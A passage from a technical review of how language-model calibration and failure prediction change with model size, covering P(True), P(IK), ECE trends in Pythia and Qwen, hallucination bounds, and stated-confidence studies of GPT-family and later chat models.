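Expected calibration error (ECE) on BIG-bench, computed with ten equal-count bins, fell as the models grew, and calibration also improved with size in almost all the other tests. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems on which their accuracy was poor, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

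Calibration also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. These came from the same BIG-bench subtask as the question, so they may have conveyed something about that subtask's answers as well as the format.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" undid much of this. Kadavath and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and raising the number of solved examples from 5 to 20 didn't help. The new option requires a model to judge whether each of the others is correct, instead of only comparing them, which is closer to what a user wants to know about a free-text answer.

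In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from human preferences between replies. Those versions looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on all three tests tried. This suggests that the training had mostly sharpened the probabilities by a common factor, although Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort them in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

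### P(True) and the model's own answers

Open questions, unlike multiple-choice ones, don't supply candidate answers, so Kadavath and colleagues used P(True), in which the model judges its own answers. The model produced each answer by randomly sampling tokens from its own probabilities. In some versions, the judgement prompt also listed five sampled answers for comparison or began with 20 solved examples of the whole exercise.

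The questions came from trivia, arithmetic, the GSM8K math problems, Lambada (filling in a word missing from a passage) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging answers from elsewhere. The 52B model was well calibrated when it judged answer options from BIG-bench, half of them correct and half randomly chosen wrong ones, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. When it judged its own answers without solved examples, its P(True) was poorly calibrated. Values were typically near 50%, and nearly all its arithmetic answers, including the wrong ones, got more than 50%. Right answers still tended to get higher values than wrong ones.

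Adding solved examples corrected the calibration but improved AUROC much less. From the examples, a model can learn how often answers of this kind are right, which moves all its confidences up or down, without learning which particular answers are wrong. Listing several sampled answers in the prompt helped on short-answer tasks but was less useful for programs and worked mathematics.

Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. For example, answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this to mean that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

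The Brier score was less clearly related to model size. It didn't fall with size on HumanEval, and its trends on arithmetic and GSM8K also looked unpromising. This is because the smallest models got almost everything wrong on these tasks, which made their failures easy to predict. A model that is right 2% of the time gets a Brier score of about 0.02 by always giving a confidence of 0.02.

Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment, where models of each size judged answers written by models of every size. When judges evaluate the same answers, the accuracy of those answers is also the same, so any difference in AUROC must come from the judges. Larger judges did better. Judges of all sizes also found answers from smaller models easier to classify. A large model therefore has a harder task than a small one when it evaluates its own answers, yet AUROC still rose with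 size. This experiment is the best evidence in the study that size helps failure prediction.

The trend did not extend to every signal. Kadavath and colleagues also drew 200 answers per question and computed their entropy, a measure of how widely the answers vary, expecting that a model that can answer a question correctly would keep giving the same answer. On HumanEval, the AUROC of this signal fell as models grew. Larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs, so varied answers no longer indicated uncertainty. Sample agreement could mislead in the same way if two different correct programs were treated as disagreeing.

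### P(IK), a trained predictor

P(True) needs an answer to judge. P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a prediction from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. The model answers each training question 30 times.
2. The share of right answers becomes the target. If 20 of the 30 are right, the training data contain 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".
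3. A small extra output layer, called a value head, reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question and produces a probability.
4. Training adjusts the head and the whole model together so that this probability matches the labels.

One set of predictors was trained only on trivia, and another on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and a set of Python programming tasks. The table shows results for the 52B model. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

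| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

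On arithmetic, the predictor trained on trivia ranked the questions very well, but its confidences were at the wrong level, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the predictor that had seen arithmetic. On Lambada, it scored worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get, because it gave low values to almost everything. Predictors were usually underconfident on new kinds of task, but not always. On GSM8K, training on four tasks instead of one turned underconfidence into overconfidence, so a user could not have corrected for the error in advance.

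When the predictors moved from trivia to the other tasks, both AUROC and calibration generally improved with model size. Calibration on Lambada was the exception, because the values there were far too low. Kadavath and colleagues tested only the 52B model on GSM8K, so that row can't show an effect of size.

P(IK) might only reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two 12B models with different pretraining data and compared them on the trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore seems to reflect mostly general difficulty and, to a small extent, something specific to the model.

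However, P(IK) did change with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%, although the predictor had been trained only on questions without added context.

### Separating size from accuracy

The four models Kadavath and colleagues studied differ mainly in size. But they all belong to one developer's series, and the calibration results come mainly from a single answer format.

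Accuracy also rose with size, and ECE falls whenever accuracy rises towards a confidence that stays the same. This happens with stated confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the small models' median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size while accuracy rose. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports that the gap in ECE between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 almost disappears after controlling for accuracy.

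Kadavath and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for every BIG-bench task, after rescaling accuracy so that random guessing scored zero, and found no noticeable correlation. This is some evidence against the idea that high accuracy alone produces good calibration, which would have given tasks with higher accuracy lower ECE. But the plot compares different tasks rather than models of different sizes on the same tasks, so accuracy could still account for some of the improvement in calibration with size.

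A better test uses a task on which accuracy doesn't rise with size. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes one by accident. It tests Pythia, a public series of eight pretrained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, every model scored only slightly better than guessing. ECE still fell with each increase in size, because the larger models' confidences were lower and closer together.

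The Pythia result shows that ECE can fall with size when accuracy stays flat. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of their own limits, but these models may only have learned not to favour any option. With four options, a model that guesses and gives each about 25% is perfectly calibrated.

More training had a similar effect to more parameters. As the 1.4B Pythia model trained, its accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but its ECE fell until the final checkpoint, where it rose, possibly because of overfitting. Zhu and colleagues also compared model sizes in four other families. ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5 (which was also trained on instructions), but LLaMA had outliers. The researchers concluded that factors other than size can affect the trend.

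### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on open pretrained models agrees with the early studies only in part, and much depends on what the confidence is about.

Even small pretrained models are fairly well calibrated when predicting the next token of ordinary text, so increasing their size can improve calibration only a little. Zhu and colleagues found an ECE below 0.1 at all eight Pythia sizes, with only a minor difference between the smallest and the largest. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated 45 checkpoints from four model families, including Pythia and Qwen. Recalibration should have reduced a model's loss on new text if its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, but the loss fell by less than 0.34% for every checkpoint.

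In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in its answer to an open question as the share of its sampled answers with the same meaning. Pretrained models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably well calibrated by this measure when they replied in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Even the small models were therefore often well calibrated, which leaves less room for improvement with scale than Kadavath and colleagues found with lettered options.

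*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of the text a model generates with the model's average loss on human text. The two should be equal, but entropy was too high and grew as the generated text got longer, a sign that errors were building up. This kind of calibration doesn't involve right or wrong answers, so the result doesn't directly test the earlier claim.

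Cao and colleagues measured calibration error in the pretrained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia, and fitted a power law relating the error to parameter count. For encyclopedia articles and stories the exponent was about −0.05, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the error by only about 11%. For code it was about −0.3, so the same increase roughly halved the error. The two newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, improved somewhat faster with size than the older ones.

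The pattern that Guo and colleagues saw in image classifiers has also appeared in text classifiers. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) describes Crivo, a series of text classifiers with 17 million to 1 billion parameters that choose from a fixed list of options. On a suite of public benchmarks, ECE rose from 0.076 for the smallest model to 0.158 for the largest, while the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.29 to 0.16. That area also reflects accuracy, so better ranking may not explain all of the improvement. The Crivo models had the lowest ECE on benchmarks where they had trained on most of the datasets, and they were overconfident on new tasks. Larger models are evidently not better calibrated just because they work with language. Like the ResNets, the Crivo models were trained to pick the right label, while Pythia and the models of Kadavath and colleagues were trained only to predict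 text.

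## What theory predicts about calibration and scale

Pretraining favours calibration because of how its loss function scores probabilities. This argument doesn't involve model size, and it applies only to some kinds of confidence.

### Why next-token training favours calibration

The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model can't tell a set of contexts apart, and the next word is "yes" in 60% of them and "no" in the rest. If the model gives "yes" a probability q, its average loss is

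−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The table compares this loss with a cruder score, which awards one point whenever a word sampled from the model's probabilities is right.

| Probability of "yes" | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.60 |

Log loss is lowest when q is 0.6, the true frequency. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if giving the true probability earns the best average score. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper. Counting points is not proper, because the best strategy is to say "yes" every time.

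A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to words that turn out to be correct 60% of the time could reduce its loss by giving 0.6 instead. This simple correction requires no new facts, and if it still helps, the model has not finished learning. A small model that has finished learning should therefore be calibrated too, even though it predicts the next word less accurately than a large one.

The correction has to help on new text, because a network that has memorised its training examples can lower its training loss by becoming overconfident, as the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues did. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between such classifiers and language models to when training stops. Developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training as the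 held-out loss gets worse.

Measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit this account. The ECE of next-token predictions was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points in ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, ECE was 0.76 points lower at 72B than at 0.5B, but the difference between 14B and 72B was within sampling noise. The difference between Qwen3 0.6B and 14B was also within sampling noise.

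The power laws in their paper describe how much the members of an ensemble, a group of similar models trained separately, disagree about the next token. Disagreement falls as the parameter count raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20. The paper gives no scaling law for calibration, and lower disagreement is only weak evidence of better calibration, since the members could agree and all be overconfident. The paper's calibration tests show no common trend with scale. The gain from correcting the top token's probability was always small. It generally shrank as the Qwen2.5 models grew but was largest in the biggest Pythia model.

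### Calibration over the meanings of answers

To study calibration on free-text answers, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers to each question from the model's unmodified probabilities and group them by meaning. They use the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and count the model as right if that group matches the reference answer.

If 35 of a model's 50 answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean Paris, its confidence is 0.7. If only 60% of the answers with this confidence are right, the model could reduce its loss on such questions by lowering the probability of every phrasing of its leading answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss.

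Making the correction is harder than in the yes-or-no example because the model writes one token at a time. An answer that begins with "It's" could end with "Paris" or "Rome", so the model has to predict how its answer is likely to end before it can adjust the first token. It doesn't have to identify the right answer. A second theorem shows that if the model can make these predictions at every point in its answer, a small addition to the network could carry out the correction. The argument assumes that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn, which has only partial theoretical support.

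The theory therefore predicts calibration under three conditions. The model must have learned by minimising log loss, as it does in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers, but not in reinforcement learning. The questions must resemble its training text. The model must also be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, which it usually can't do if it has to work through a hard problem first.

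None of these conditions involves parameter count or accuracy. A small model that knows few capitals can still be calibrated if it spreads its answers over many cities, so that its low confidence matches its low accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by plotting calibration error against accuracy, their stand-in for scale. They found no correlation among pretrained models that answered without step-by-step reasoning.

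Many of the other combinations of model and answer style were overconfident, and their accuracy limits their calibration error. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error.

Size could still matter indirectly if small models are worse at predicting their own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this ability in pretrained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. They added a small trainable component to each model and trained it to give, immediately after a GSM8K question, the final answers the model would normally have reached. Calibration error was high where this failed. It failed at every size when the models reasoned step by step, but only at 0.5B when they answered in full sentences. The 0.5B result comes from one model on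 one dataset, but it suggests a minimum size below which the theory may not apply.

The theory does not explain why Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on lettered options improved with size. Nakkiran and colleagues treat multiple choice as a special case of their results, and they acknowledge the earlier trend but do not explain it. Small models may have learned the lettered format less well, in which case the questions would not resemble their training text closely enough for the theory to apply.

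### Errors that build up in generated text

The loss argument applies to predictions about text that people wrote. A model writing a long passage continues its own text, including any mistakes. Entropy calibration, which Cao and colleagues study, requires the model's entropy (its average log loss on text it wrote) to equal its average log loss on human text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that full next-token calibration makes entropy and loss equal when the context is human text. The two can still differ when the context is the model's own text, so good next-token calibration is compatible with the growing entropy that Cao and colleagues observed.

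Cao and colleagues analysed a toy model to predict how this error should change with scale. The model counts the tokens in its training data and generates text from those counts. If it produces a token that appeared only once in the data, it "derails" and generates near-random text from then on. The error therefore depends on how often the model produces such tokens.

Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. After m training tokens, the chance of producing a token seen once is proportional to

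m^(1/α − 1)

If α is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0. More data makes some rare words familiar, but it also contains new rare ones. Cao and colleagues measured α for three datasets and compared the predicted exponents with those for real pretrained models.

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
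| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, multiplying the data by 10 leaves 10^(−0.10), or 79%, of the error. A tenfold reduction in error would take 10^10 times as much data, which is infeasible. With an exponent of −0.33, the same reduction would take about 1,000 times as much.

The match in the table is encouraging but loose. The predicted exponents are for the amount of data and the measured ones are for parameter count, so the comparison assumes that developers increase both in proportion. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which is possible only if α is above 1. The positive exponent for encyclopedia articles is therefore better read as predicting almost no improvement rather than growing error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.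 They suspect that the newer families improve faster because developers now finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text.

In theory, the error can be corrected, even though it improves slowly with scale. Sampling at a lower temperature reduces entropy, but it raises the loss on human text, which Cao and colleagues treat as a loss of diversity. They prove that a different method could correct the entropy without raising the loss, provided another model could predict how much entropy would follow each possible next token. The method takes too much computation to use, since it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

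### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that better calibration makes a model less truthful about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch and where. Their proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that the model writes without a prompt.

Imagine 1,000 posts about lunches, of which 500 report something that appears in no other post. Any of those 500 facts would have been new if its post had come last, so about half of future posts should also contain a new fact. A calibrated model, in the sense Kalai and Vempala use, generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text. It must therefore spend about half its output on lunches it has never read about. It can't tell which of these took place, and the plausible lunches that never happened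 vastly outnumber those that did. Nearly all of that half will be false. The general result is

rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small terms

Later work has examined both sides of this bound. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that falsehoods must occur from the stronger claim that their rate is close to the share of unseen facts. The weaker claim requires only that the share of unseen facts exceed a small error term. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reduced falsehoods by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well.

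The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same posts has the same minimum falsehood rate if its calibration is unchanged. If it is better calibrated, the minimum is higher. When half the facts appear only once in the posts, the minimum is about 40% for a model with a miscalibration of 0.1 and about 50% for a perfectly calibrated model.

More data helps only if it lowers the share of facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law data this share often stays constant as datasets grow. Cao and colleagues calculate the same quantity for rare tokens. If facts followed a power law with the α of the story dataset, ten times as much data would lower the share only from 50% to about 40%.

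Scale could help more with other kinds of fact. The titles of published articles usually appear many times in the training data, and arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent answers about either. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references partly because they lack the capacity to store them all, a problem that more parameters could reduce.

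Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the analysis to prompts and to models that can reply "I don't know". They compare generating a valid statement with the task of classifying statements as valid or not, on a test set that is half true statements and half random errors. Any pretrained model can serve as the classifier by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They show that

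error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their true frequency. It measures miscalibration at a single cut-off and should be small after pretraining. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is tiny. A model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements must give a false one nearly 20% of the time.

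A larger model can lower this limit where it learns a pattern that a smaller one missed, but not where there is no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who compared the answers would have had reason to doubt them, so a model can state falsehoods and still give a useful signal of failure.

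### Grading that rewards guesses

A model that could say "I don't know" may still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

For example, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 64 on average. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, guessing would lower the average score to 28. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

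A larger model has to guess on fewer questions, but on those it still scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining. If it can answer 90 of 100 questions, guessing on the other ten still adds a point on average.

A model that guesses can still be calibrated, since it could attach a confidence of 10% to each guess. Miscalibration arises if training rewards right answers directly. In the yes-or-no example, a model trained for points would say "yes" every time, so its sample agreement would be 100% but its accuracy 60%. The theory of calibration over meanings doesn't cover models trained this way, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that many chat models were overconfident.

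### Why calibration does not guarantee failure prediction

Where theory predicts perfect calibration, it does not settle how well a model's confidence predicts failure, because a calibrated model may give every answer the same confidence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the loss of a fully calibrated model has two parts, one from randomness that no model could remove and one from information in the context that the model fails to use.

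A larger model can use more of that information, but this doesn't necessarily make it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The table shows three hypothetical models, all perfectly calibrated, answering the same yes-or-no questions.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Average log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 60% | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on half the answers, 0.7 on the rest | 80% | 0.468 | 0.66 |
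| 0.95 on every answer | 95% | 0.199 | 0.50 |

The model with 80% accuracy has learned that some questions are easier than others, so its confidence helps to identify errors. The model with 95% accuracy has learned enough to be equally accurate on all of them, so its confidence no longer distinguishes errors from correct answers. Log loss improves from each row to the next, while AUROC rises and then falls back to chance. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real models become better at failure prediction as they grow.

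These arguments also don't extend to stated confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues exclude from their theory. When a pretrained model writes "I'm 90% sure", log loss rewards it for predicting what a person would have written there, not for being right 90% of the time.

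## Stated confidence compared across chat models

Xiong and colleagues asked five models for an answer and a confidence written as a percentage. Comparing the results, they reported that calibration and failure prediction both improve with capability. However, next-token training does not directly train models to write accurate percentages.

### Five models and eight datasets

The models were OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from the first LLaMA. The questions came from two sets of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), one set on working out dates, one on counting objects, two on common sense (StrategyQA and one about sports), and the law and business ethics parts of MMLU.

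The plain prompt was an instruction to read the question and give an answer and a confidence, defined as how likely the answer is to be true. Explanations were not allowed, so the model had to solve mathematics problems without writing out its working. In the paper's example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The question is how many bolts it takes in total, and the reply is "3, 85%".

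| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 | 0.465 (law) | 0.561 (ethics) |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 | 0.463 (SVAMP) | 0.575 (ethics) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.485 (sports) | 0.714 (dates) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 | 0.432 (sports) | 0.650 (GSM8K) |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 | 0.520 (counting) | 0.810 (GSM8K) |

Xiong and colleagues describe a trend of falling ECE and rising AUROC as accuracy increases from GPT-3 through Vicuna and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They report that AUROC improves by about 22.2% from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is the relative increase from 0.513 to 0.627. The absolute gain is 11.4 points on a scale where chance is 50, and two thirds of it comes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

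Their description of the trend leaves out LLaMA 2, which has a higher AUROC than GPT-3.5 even though its ECE is also higher. With all five models included, AUROC doesn't rise steadily.

Vicuna doesn't fit the trend either. Its average ECE is lower than GPT-3's, although it has less than a tenth of the parameters and seems to be less accurate. AUPRC-Positive is close to accuracy when confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. By that estimate, Vicuna got about 36% of the questions right and GPT-3 about 47%, and GPT-3 was ahead on seven of the eight datasets. Vicuna's average ECE is lower only because of the date questions, where its ECE was 0.170 and GPT-3's was 0.821. On the other seven datasets, GPT-3 was slightly better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.477 against 0.503.

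GPT-4 did better than the other four models in the table, with the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets. Its lead in failure prediction was less consistent. It had the highest AUROC on only four datasets, and it was close to chance on object counting (0.520), StrategyQA (0.553) and SVAMP (0.567). Without GSM8K, its average AUROC was 0.601.

GPT-4's result alone is weak evidence that calibration improves with scale. The five models also differ in their training data and post-training, so even if calibration had improved with every increase in size, the comparison could not have shown that size was the cause. Some of GPT-4's advantage in calibration must come from its higher accuracy, because the models' stated confidence is always high and ECE falls as accuracy rises towards it.

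### Confidence between 80% and 100%

The models nearly always stated high confidence, including 100% for a large share of their wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the way people express confidence, and cite earlier research that found a similar pattern in the text such models train on. Next-token training should produce such imitation.

Telling GPT-3.5 that it was confident or cautious made little difference to its expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE was 0.274 when the prompt began "You are a confident GPT" and 0.281 when "cautious" replaced "confident".

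### Other prompts

Xiong and colleagues also tried four more elaborate prompts:

- **Step by step:** the model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and a confidence.
- **Multi-step:** the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the product of these is the overall confidence. Three steps at 90% give 73%.
- **Self-probing:** the model answers in one session, and a separate session shows it the question and answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct.
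- **Top-K:** the model lists its K best guesses with a probability for each, which makes it consider alternatives.

The step-by-step prompt improved GPT-4's calibration on GSM8K but worsened its failure prediction. With the plain prompt, ECE was 0.31 and AUROC was 0.81. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 gave the constant 100% confidence described earlier and was 93.6% accurate. ECE therefore fell to 0.064, and AUROC fell to 0.5 because stated confidence no longer distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

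GPT-3.5's results on five datasets show where the improvement in ECE came from. Each cell gives the value for the plain prompt, followed by the value for the step-by-step prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.0% → 80.3% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Dates | 47.0% → 73.2% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8% → 67.9% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
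| Law | 45.5% → 51.7% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| Business ethics | 67.0% → 61.0% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 |

ECE fell by about as much as accuracy rose, and on business ethics, where accuracy fell, ECE rose. AUROC showed no consistent improvement. (If the paper's main table is right to give 0.57 for the plain prompt on dates, AUROC there didn't change.) Xiong and colleagues also conclude that these prompts mostly made the models more accurate and did little to improve how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

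GPT-3.5's stated confidence predicted failures better with the top-K prompt, with an average AUROC of about 0.65 on these datasets, compared with 0.56 for the step-by-step prompt. However, top-K doesn't ask for reasoning, and accuracy with it on GSM8K was only 22.8%. No prompt was best in every case. Top-K helped GPT-3.5 most, while self-probing helped GPT-4 most consistently, though the gains were smaller for GPT-4.

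### Sampling and combining answers

Sample agreement identified errors much better than stated confidence did. When Xiong and colleagues sampled five step-by-step answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and measured their agreement, AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.548 to 0.927. Correct calculations tend to reach the same number, while mistakes lead to different ones.

The benefit was smaller on datasets with few possible answers. AUROC rose from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA and from 0.522 to 0.656 on law, while the average over five datasets rose from 0.564 to 0.730. Changing the signal in a single model therefore gained 16.6 points, more than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with stated confidence, although the two averages cover different sets of questions.

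Other ways to make the answers vary are to rephrase the question or to add a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by a random answer. The theory behind the hint is that a model abandons an answer more easily when it is unsure. Both methods gave an average AUROC of about 0.69, somewhat lower than simply repeating the question. Drawing more than five samples helped, with diminishing gains up to 13, the largest number tried.

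Two other methods combine agreement among samples with the model's statements. The first, Avg-Conf, weights each sample by its stated confidence. Suppose three of five samples give the answer 12, with confidences of 90, 90 and 80, and the other two give different answers, with confidences of 60 and 80. Agreement is 3/5, or 0.60, while Avg-Conf is 260/400, or 0.65.

The second method, Pair-Rank, takes several top-K lists and uses only the order of the guesses. It looks for the probabilities that best explain the lists, assuming that answer u appears above answer v with probability

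P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

With only two candidates, if u ranks first in four of five lists, Pair-Rank gives u a probability of 0.8. It doesn't use the stated percentages, so their inflation doesn't affect the result.

On six datasets with GPT-4, Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement. The paper recommends Avg-Conf for failure prediction, and it had the highest AUROC on five of the six datasets. But its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.41, worse than chance, and all three methods had an average AUROC of about 0.67 across the six datasets.

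Xiong and colleagues report sampling results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with different prompts, not for all five models under one prompt, so their evidence about capability is limited to stated confidence.

### Eleven later models

Three years later, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) reported a larger comparison of newer models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions and preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses in advance. Five of the models were marketed as reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

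For most question sets, the prompt asked for brief reasoning before the answer and the confidence. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and on reading comprehension from the SAT, a college entrance exam.

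Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For example, it might guess that a 25-year-old man will die at 78 and give a 35% chance of being within 5 years. American life tables supply the actual probability for that guess, so the researchers don't need to know when any particular person died.

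Within 1 year, the hardest condition, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the actual probability did. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy, so making a task harder lowers confidence less than it lowers accuracy, and overconfidence grows.

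This effect complicates comparisons between models of different capability. A test that is hard for a weak model may be easy for a strong one, so the strong model can look less overconfident without being more sensitive to its own errors. On an even easier test, it may look worse because it is underconfident. On the SAT questions, o3 was right 97.7% of the time with an average confidence of 75.6%, for an ECE of 0.22. The smaller Llama was right 83.8% of the time but had an ECE of 0.12.

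LifeEval largely avoids this problem because even the best possible guesses would score only 56.8% on average, and most of the models came close to that.

| LifeEval averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
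| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The fourth row measures the hard-easy effect. A model that guessed as well as possible but never adjusted its confidence to the difficulty would score 1. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053.

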